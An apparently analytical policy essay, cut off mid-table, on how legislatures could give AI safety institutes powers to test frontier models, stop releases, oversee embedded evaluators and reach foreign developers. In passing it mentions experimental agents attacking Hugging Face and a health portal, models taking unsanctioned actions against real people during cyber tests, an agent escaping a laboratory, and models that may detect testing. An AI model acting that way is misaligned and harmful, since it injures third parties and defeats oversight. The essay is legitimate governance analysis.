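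A statute can also let a court order a company to hire the auditor it promised or to stop using a model until it has fixed a fault. But SB 53 provides only for fines, so passing a statute doesn't guarantee a useful remedy. It doesn't guarantee honest reporting either, as the California attorney general's dispute with OpenAI suggests, but it can at least give someone the legal authority to demand the records.

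Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of the September letter wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but thought these would go only as far as the companies allowed. Even the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (both quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

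### Does writing down current practice raise standards or freeze them?

A statute would at first raise voluntary commitments, at least those of the companies that lag. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 52 percent. The highest score any framework received was 35 percent. A law that required each company to match its competitors' best practices would therefore improve every framework, but all would still fall far short of the standards in the industries used for comparison.

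A statute can freeze commitments that later turn out to be too narrow. If Congress had enacted the White House commitments word for word in 2023, the duty to protect unreleased weights would have had legal force, which would have been a gain given the later scores. But the testing commitment focused on models that were about to be released, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal experiment. Congress would have had to pass another law to address failures during internal use.

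Legislatures can reduce this danger by fixing the duty in the statute and leaving the method to documents that are easier to revise. Under Europe's code, evaluations should be at least state of the art, so a test that was acceptable in 2025 may not be acceptable in 2027. California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish such practices, so whatever they agree on could enter California frameworks without a new law. This keeps the practices current, but it also lets six large companies influence the standard the state will apply to them and their smaller rivals.

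There is little sign yet that legal minimums stop companies from promising more than the law requires. Anthropic's voluntary policy still covers matters that its California compliance framework does not, and the accord came nine months after SB 53 took effect. Nine months is a short period, though, and public anger over the summer's incidents probably did more to produce the accord than any law.

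Copying a promise into a statute can also preserve its weaknesses. In 2024 the British government planned to make the existing commitments legally binding, and the Tony Blair Institute paper advised against writing them into primary legislation as they stood. The Seoul pledge not to develop a model above an intolerable level of risk lets each company choose that level. If Parliament had enacted the pledge unchanged, a developer whose model approached its threshold could have complied by raising the threshold.

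## What legal powers should a safety institute have?

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depend on voluntary cooperation, since neither can make a developer show it an unreleased model.

### Two institutes without powers

AISI studies the dangers of advanced models, builds tests for them, and runs them on the leading developers' models. No statute establishes it, so ministers can move, rename or close it without asking Parliament. The website that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) describes AISI as a research organisation within the science department, but by September the minister for AI worked from the Cabinet Office and a department that also covers business and trade.

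CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Senate bill mentioned in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) would write the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards.

AISI has done a good deal of testing through voluntary access. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert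 warns of catastrophe* reports a Cabinet Office statement that AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

These statements show that tests took place, but not much about what changed as a result. OpenAI gave a more useful account in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But any company would want to know about flaws like these, so a finding that delayed a profitable launch would be a harder test of its goodwill.

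Some developers have refused to give the institute access to their models. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

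Ministers may have a legitimate reason for not saying which companies refused access, since naming a model under test could reveal a company's launch plans. But bad publicity is the main penalty for refusing, and companies avoid it if ministers don't name them.

### Five different jobs

People who want AISI to have "teeth" may have quite different powers in mind. Suppose a new model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. Five kinds of official work might follow:

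| Function | Work on the virus model | Legal power needed | Who does this for frontier models in Britain | Who does it in the US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Find out how to measure the ability | None | AISI | CAISI |
| **Testing** | Measure it in this model | Access to the model | AISI, by agreement | CAISI, by agreement |
| **Standard-setting** | Decide how much help is too much, and what safeguards are adequate | Power to make rules, if the standards are to bind anyone | Nobody, though AISI will propose international standards | NIST, for voluntary standards |
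| **Supervision** | Check that the developer maintains the safeguards | Power to demand records and inspect | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Enforcement** | Fine the developer or stop the release | Power to issue orders and penalties | Nobody | Nobody under a frontier statute |

A safety institute can do research well without legal powers, but to test models it needs the power to require access to them. Giving AISI that power wouldn't make it a regulator, because it would still have no say over whether a model is released.

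AISI is already moving towards standard-setting. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If Parliament later made those standards binding, AISI would in effect have written the rules without being a regulator.

### One body or two?

The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator, with authority to oversee developers and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute paper instead recommends making AISI an independent technical body outside the department. AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers, but would not regulate them.

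The best argument for a single body is that few people can design a good test for a model that might detect that it is being tested. A separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for these people or take AISI's findings on trust. A single body could also act faster. If its testers found the virus problem on the Friday before a Monday launch, it could act without first explaining the problem to another agency.

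How candid developers are with AISI depends on what it can share with the regulator. The usual argument for two separate bodies, that developers will be more candid with a tester that can't punish them, is therefore only partly convincing. If AISI had to pass on everything it learned, a company's lawyers would treat the two bodies as one, but if it could pass on nothing, the regulator would know less than AISI's researchers. A statute has to include rules for sharing information whether testing and regulation are done by two agencies or by two parts of one. It could require AISI to hand over the results of mandatory tests and any evidence of serious danger, while keeping voluntary research confidential.

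I think the stronger reason for separating advice from enforcement is that a body doing both would have to judge its own advice. The Cabinet Office says that AISI works closely with companies, including Anthropic, to make their models safer. Suppose AISI recommends a filter, the developer installs it, and the filter fails. If AISI were also the regulator, it would find it awkward to fine the company for relying on that filter.

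Testers can also cause incidents. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests. AISI disclosed this and changed its procedures, but if it were also the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself as well as the developers. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. This separation allows the board to criticise the rules as well as the airline.

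On balance, two bodies look better than one, provided the regulator can use AISI's staff and tests instead of hiring and developing its own. The delay is manageable because a statute could, for example, require the regulator to answer a formal warning from AISI within 48 hours and give reasons if it decides to do nothing.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* that AISI is not a regulator, and says its voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent must be protected and strengthened. Britain has no statutory access to models and no powers to restrict or halt deployment, and the committee wants it to fill those gaps. The report's summary doesn't name the body that should hold these powers, but it says decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

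A third possibility is a regulator for AI in general. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain. Such a body could help people whose employer's software had treated them unfairly. But those complaints would probably far outnumber dangerous frontier models, so the frontier work would need its own staff and budget.

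### Where other legislatures put the work

| Body | Can it test models? | Can it make rules? | How does it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | Yes | The Commission can amend thresholds and criteria | The Commission can fine, restrict or recall |
| **New York's office in the Department of Financial Services** | No express testing role | Yes | Fines for failing to file; the attorney general pursues the larger penalties |
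| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | No | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | The attorney general sues |
| **US Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act** | CAISI belongs to the same department | Yes, within limits | Emergency orders to suspend a model |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to a single body. It is short of capacity because its small evaluation unit has to assess models and help the Commission enforce the law. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies are based, so it has a reason to be lenient that a separate agency wouldn't have.

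New York chose a department with experience supervising companies. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department can pass incident reports to the attorney general and, from 2028, recommend changes to the law in an annual report. But bank examiners may not know how to test a model for biological dangers, so the department will have to hire or borrow specialists.

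Large developers will pay a pro rata share of the New York office's costs. If the office cost $12 million a year and six companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. The levy protects the office from a legislature that is more willing to pass AI laws than to fund them. It also makes the office dependent on a few companies, but a company that refused to pay, for example because it disliked a decision, would still owe the money.

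California assigned AI incident reports to an agency that handles earthquakes and fires. That choice makes some sense for receiving urgent reports, but not for deciding whether a developer's account of an incident is believable.

Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department responsible for federal supervision. Only the Secretary, not even the president, could suspend dangerous models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This exclusive authority would spare developers contradictory orders. But CAISI's testers and the officials who acted on their results would answer to the same Secretary, whose department also exists to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

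### What an access power has to say

A clause saying "the institute may test frontier models" would be inadequate, because a developer could comply by giving officials an ordinary customer account. The officials would then be testing the model with its filters on, and would learn little about what it could do without them.

The EU's AI Act has the most developed version of these powers now in force. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or if the provider's documents are insufficient. It can require access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. Its request must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing, which are sensible protections for the company. But the article is designed for investigations and gives officials no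 routine right to see each new model before release.

A fuller clause would settle six matters:

| Matter | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions** | The planned release, any version in extensive internal use, and a version without refusals or filters | The public version may be the least dangerous one |
| **Depth** | Enough queries for reliable tests, the model's reasoning and activity logs, and the ability to fine-tune it; inspection of weights on the developer's premises if other methods are inadequate | Prompts alone may not reveal hidden abilities |
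| **Timing** | From the first day of extensive internal use, a fixed period before release, and after a serious incident | Some models never reach the public |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials may share results with the regulator but not with competitors; weights stay with the developer unless a court agrees otherwise | A central store of weights would attract spies |
| **Appeal** | A specialist judge hears objections within days, and testing continues unless the judge stops it | A company could otherwise use an appeal to run out the clock |
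| **Sanction** | Daily fines linked to turnover, and no release until officials have had the required access | A small fixed fine is just a fee |

Senator Warner's July bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in in less than three minutes.

Developers will object most to the rule on depth, and they have some reason to. Letting officials fine-tune an unreleased model exposes more of it than letting them ask it questions, and a careless institute could leak what it learned. The statute could require officials to start with the least intrusive method and explain in writing why they need more. It should also make the institute liable for leaks.

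### The power to stop

A stop power needs a rule for uncertain evidence, because testers will rarely be sure. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

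Officials could almost never use a power to pause models if they had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, but they could stop every model if any doubt were enough. One answer is to tie the length of a pause to the strength of the evidence. A credible test result that the developer can't explain might justify a two-week pause, while a longer one would need evidence that the danger is serious and that lesser measures, such as restricting access to known customers, would not work. The power must also cover a developer's internal use of its models.

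AISI should be able to recommend a stop, but the regulator should issue the order. A minister could have a separate power for national emergencies. British MPs have proposed a similar power in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government shut down data centres hosting a catastrophically dangerous system (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). This power would be very imprecise, because the same data centre may also host a hospital's records.

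The British government hasn't settled any of this. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted at a hearing in October that the government had not decided how or when to act.

### Auditors and assessors inside the company

Private assessors might do some of this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and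 ask for delays.

METR's first large assessment under this kind of access estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, headcount and test results (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

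In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's access was clearly valuable, because an outsider with only the public documents would have struggled to make that judgement. But the finding did not legally oblige Anthropic to act. The Commons committee had this sort of case in mind when it warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action if public and company assessments differ.

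The public also saw only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the valuable right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

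Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though the terms were worse and the company could have vetoed it. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there were fewer secrets to remove. Reviews based on deeper access will usually need more redaction.

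On 30 November, Burnham, the prime minister, suggested embedding independent experts in the laboratories. When Byrne then raised the redactions, Burnham replied that even people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A statute could deal with the redactions by sending the complete report to the regulator and a redacted one to the public. New York's law already requires developers to keep, for five years, the information they redact from their own published documents.

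| | AISI today | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the assessor?** | The government | Anthropic | The developer, subject to independence rules |
| **Who pays?** | Taxpayers | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | The developer |
| **What does the assessor examine?** | The model, as far as the developer allows | Internal data, staff and models | Whether the developer followed its framework and transparency duties |
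| **Who can end the access?** | The developer | Anthropic | Nobody, while the law applies |
| **What follows a bad finding?** | Advice | Publication, with redactions | Publication, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. On closeness, METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's criteria for independence cover shareholdings and financial dependence, while the rules for accountants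 would also cover living with someone at the company.

Embedded assessors can still notice things that a yearly audit of documents would miss. A legislature could keep them but have the regulator choose them, allow only the regulator to remove them, and make developers pay for them through a common fund. In a related arrangement under British financial law, the regulator can order a bank to pay for a report by an independent expert, and can appoint the expert itself.

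Some subjects would still need official testers. An aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, whereas private groups might be well suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because a dozen consultancies should not hold instructions for checking whether a model can design a weapon.

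### Staff, pay and conflicts of interest

An institute has to hire from the same small group of people as the companies it tests. AISI pays its researchers more than ordinary civil servants, but developers often pay twice as much again or more, not counting shares. The November Budget allocated £500 million across frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. How much this helps AISI depends on how the money is divided, and money for computers won't keep a researcher if a developer offers three times the salary. A regulator therefore needs an exemption from civil service pay scales, written into the statute so that a future finance minister can't quietly withdraw it.

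People who move between AI companies and government bring knowledge into government, but they also create conflicts of interest. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. It asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to manage. A frontier regulator should treat some conflicts as that serious. Someone who decides whether to stop a company's model should not work for that company or its main competitor, because stopping one developer helps the other.

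Junior testers need lighter rules. A two-year ban on joining any developer would protect their independence, but few good researchers would accept a job that barred them from most of the jobs they might take next. The institute would deal with most of the risk if it required them to sell their shares in AI companies, kept them from testing a former employer's models for a year or two, and put them on paid leave for a few months before they joined a developer.

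An institute with legal powers should also be more accountable to Parliament than AISI has been. Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI in July. In a letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne complained that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. This is discourteous from a research group, but would be unacceptable from a body that could demand a company's unreleased models. The statute should require the institute to give evidence when a committee asks, in private if necessary, and to publish each year how often it sought access, who refused, and how it responded.

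## How far can one jurisdiction's law reach, and should it displace others?

A British power to demand unreleased models would apply mostly to foreign-owned companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group, OpenAI and Anthropic have only offices there, and DeepSeek runs its business from China. Parliament can pass a law that covers all of them, but it needs some connection between each company and Britain to justify doing so, and the regulator needs a way to enforce the law.

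### Connections that bring a foreign developer within the law

A jurisdiction's law usually reaches a developer because the developer offers its model there. The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a developer that sells there over the internet is covered even if it has no European staff. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

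A law about selling models doesn't cover models a developer keeps for its own use, unless it makes the right to sell depend on how the company behaves everywhere. Britain's corruption law already reaches conduct abroad. Under the Bribery Act 2010, prosecutors can charge a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain with failing to prevent bribery anywhere in the world. A frontier law could similarly require every company that sells models in Britain to have a safety framework for models it uses only abroad.

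Operating in the country is a narrower basis for jurisdiction. It gives the regulator offices to inspect and staff to question, but a law limited to models trained in Britain would cover very few, and a developer could move its next training run abroad.

A third approach, used in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is to cover companies that supply essential services, such as electricity or health care. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill covers companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, whether or not they have an establishment there.

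Some laws also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint one before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. South Korea requires a representative only from foreign companies whose revenue or number of users exceeds certain levels. A representative with little more than a rented office gives officials a local contact but few assets to seize.

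### Enforcing against a company with nothing to seize

Courts in one country generally refuse to collect another country's fines. If a British regulator fines a developer that has no British assets, the regulator usually can't get a court in California or Hangzhou to collect the fine.

Clearview AI, a New York company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, shows how slow it can be to enforce a law against a foreign company. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. More than three years after the fine, the tribunals had settled little beyond whether British law could apply. When Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act in October 2025, 4chan's lawyers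 said it wouldn't pay, and 4chan was already suing Ofcom in an American court.

Regulators have more success when they act on the companies that a firm does business with. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a website, or internet providers to block it. A frontier AI law could create similar powers over app stores and cloud companies. It could also bar hospitals and power companies from buying from a developer that ignored the regulator. This may be the most useful measure, because those customers are in Britain and have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

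All of these measures work by threatening the developer's local sales. A company with £500 million of British revenue would probably pay a £50 million fine to protect it, but a company that gives away its model weights has no such revenue.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot how they used personal data. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model or use a copy run by another company.

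Once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, a national law can reach the people who use them and the companies that host them, but it can barely reach the developer. A regulator could order a hospital to stop using a dangerous model for diagnosis, but it couldn't stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server. So money for cyber defence would probably do more good against criminal misuse than another duty on the developer.

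### The October clause in Britain's cyber bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the rules on computer security for essential services. It contained little about AI at first.

In October, after the summer's incidents, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk that spreads across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) linked this work to essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

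A week later the government tabled a new clause, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

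Both accounts can be right, because one describes the government's purpose and the other describes the powers it would get. Ministers may want only incident reports today, but a later government could use any power the wording allows.

Smith's phrase "anywhere in the world" is less alarming than it sounds, because the rest of the bill already applies to foreign suppliers. The important limit is the link to an essential service. She explains that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier". The bill as introduced allowed a regulator to give a company that designation only if the company supplied goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, relied on computer systems to do so, and could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life if those systems failed.

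If the new clause relies on that test, it would sort developers roughly like this:

| Case | Could the developer be a critical supplier? |
|---|---|
| **An electricity company balances its network with a model that runs on an American developer's servers** | Probably |
| **The same company's staff use a chatbot to draft emails** | Probably not, because nobody would lose power if it failed |
| **A hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers** | Doubtful, because the developer supplies nothing directly, though Smith thinks open-weight models could be covered |
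| **An experimental agent escapes from a foreign laboratory and breaks into a hospital that isn't a customer** | No |

The last case resembles the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, and a law about suppliers would not cover it. The clause could still help the hospital's regulator investigate, but the company holding the agent's logs might have no duty under British law to hand them over. Such a clause is therefore a poor substitute for a frontier statute, and it is an overstatement to call it regulation of AI companies in general.

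Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have about one day to examine it. Much of the detail will come later, in regulations. According to an earlier UK government factsheet, ministers must consult before making regulations under the bill, and both Houses must then approve them. That is a real check, but MPs and peers will only be able to accept or reject ministers' definition of an AI supplier.

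Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that a company that disobeys a minister's national security direction under the bill could face a fine of £17 million or 10 percent of turnover. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, 10 percent would be $2 billion, more than three times the maximum the Commission could fine it as a provider of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

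None of this was law by late November. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament. Even after it passes, developers are unlikely to have new AI duties until ministers make the regulations.

### Would a British law cost Britain its access?

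In October the AI minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds told the BBC Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed one. He also thought making independent testing before release a legal duty would be counter-productive, and said no single country could pass such a law on its own.

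That last point is wrong as a claim about frontier laws in general. South Korea passed one on its own, and so did California, a US state. But Korea's fines are tiny, and California mostly requires disclosure. None of the five enacted laws requires developers to submit every new frontier model to government testers before release, so nobody has tried the duty Reynolds was talking about.

Companies would have little reason to leave the British market over duties they already perform elsewhere. Suppose a developer makes £300 million a year in profit from British customers. If Britain asked for the safety framework the developer had already written for California, plus copies of its incident reports, the extra work might cost £1 million, and the developer would still make £299 million by staying.

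Testing before release is different. If British officials needed 30 days with each model, the developer could start the testing early enough to launch everywhere on the same day, or launch in America first and in Britain a month later. Delaying the British launch would do the developer little harm but leave British users behind, which is roughly what Reynolds fears.

#### The evidence on delayed releases

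The most direct evidence comes from a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. According to Smith, the study found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. She blames this on "regulatory friction".

Britain had no frontier AI law, so the kind of statute Reynolds was rejecting did not cause the 7 percent. Data protection, copyright and online safety law may each have contributed, as may business reasons such as a shortage of computing capacity or a decision to launch at home first. The two percentages don't distinguish between these causes.

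Europe's extra four percentage points are a rough guide to what stricter law might do. If EU regulation caused the whole gap and Britain copied it exactly, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That would be noticeable, but far from a loss of access. The true effect could be smaller, because other differences between the EU and Britain, such as the number of languages, may explain part of the gap. It could also be larger, because a developer that accepts EU rules to reach a market of about 450 million people might not accept similar rules to reach Britain's 69 million or so.

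A count of releases also leaves out what matters most about them. "Delayed or withheld" covers both a model that arrived a week late and one that never came, and a minor update counts as much as the best hacking model in the world. Few people would notice if the four extra releases were all minor updates, but if one of them was the model British banks needed to find security holes in their own software, the percentage would badly understate the damage.

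Earlier launches suggest that delays depend on how developers expect regulators to behave, as well as on the wording of the law. In 2023 Britain still had nearly the same data protection law as the EU, but Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March and in the EU in July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Anthropic opened its Claude website to British users in July 2023 and to EU users the following May.

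Withdrawals can also be short, because a company with customers waiting has a reason to negotiate. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for users to object to training on their data.

#### Access for AISI

Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. This worry is more serious than the loss of a product, because AISI's access depends on goodwill and a company could reduce it without losing sales.

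But the goodwill is fragile even without a law. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. Ministers were already having to negotiate for access they had once largely taken for granted, and they had no legal right to it.

The American government could also retaliate against Britain for a law it disliked, even if every company were willing to comply. Senators have already asked the Trump administration how it decides to restrict access to risky models. If the administration can decide who gets a powerful hacking model before its general release, it could leave Britain off the list. This seems the best version of Reynolds's argument. The leading open-weight models trail the frontier by only six or seven months in hacking, so if British defenders got a new model six months late, attackers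 might have something similar by then.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is clearly right about the law, and the EU has set such terms for its own market. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has also called for testing before release to become the norm. Her call doesn't directly contradict Reynolds, since companies can follow a norm without a statute, but it suggests that the government's own security officials don't think today's arrangements are enough.

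Parliament could answer most of the objection by introducing the duties at different times. It could require safety frameworks and incident reports now, since these cost little and developers already produce them for other governments. It could also legislate for testing before release, but let ministers bring that duty into force only once the United States or the EU had an equivalent, or the main developers had agreed terms with AISI. Ministers might never do so, but requiring them to explain the delay to Parliament each year would make it harder for them to put it off unnoticed.

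### When federal law displaces state law

American states face a version of the same problem, but federal law can also displace their laws, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject.

In May 2025, before any state frontier AI law existed, the U.S. House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

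President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws in general, not just frontier laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also directed his advisers to draft a federal framework for Congress that would leave in place state laws on matters such as child safety. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the order itself displaced no state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 came into force in January as planned.

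The lawsuits would also have difficulties. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. A court could distinguish AI models from pork, but the decision makes it hard to argue that a state law unlawfully interferes with interstate commerce just because most of the businesses it affects are elsewhere.

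Representatives Obernolte and Trahan returned to legislation in June 2026 with a discussion draft that included a three-year bar on state laws. The draft's own frontier duties applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. If such a bar had started on 1 January 2027 and covered all three state frontier laws, it would have suspended New York's law on the day that law took effect and Illinois's audits for their first two years. At the growth rate Kumar and Manning assume, the world's AI compute would increase 64-fold in the three years before the states could act again.

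A federal bar on state laws also needs to come with a federal rule that applies to private parties. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures without regulating any private person. Congress can avoid this problem by giving developers federal duties, or a federal right to operate free of state duties. The June draft combined its bar with federal duties, so it would probably have been easier to defend in court than a moratorium without them.

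Whether preemption raises or lowers safety depends on the law that replaces the state ones. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and made it the only frontier law in the country. Developers would have to report losses of control that injured nobody, which no state requires, and the Commerce Department could suspend a model. But a developer with high revenue and modest AI spending would drop out of the heavier tier, and outside assessments of only the very largest companies would replace Illinois's audits. The change might be worth the narrower coverage because the incident rules are so much better.

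Congress hadn't made any such choice by December 2026. Trahan was revising her proposals in November, the proposed SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and talks in the Senate had stalled. The 45-day access bill had failed because of a single objection.

#### A uniform rule or a minimum standard

A federal law can set a minimum and let states add to it, or it can set the only rule. There are several versions in between, and a few words can decide which state duties survive. Suppose a federal law required safety frameworks and reports of incidents within 72 hours, but no audits:

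| What the federal law says about state laws | Illinois's audits | California's 15-day reporting rule | California's suit against OpenAI under general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States may require more** | Continue | Continues, but the federal deadline is stricter | Continues |
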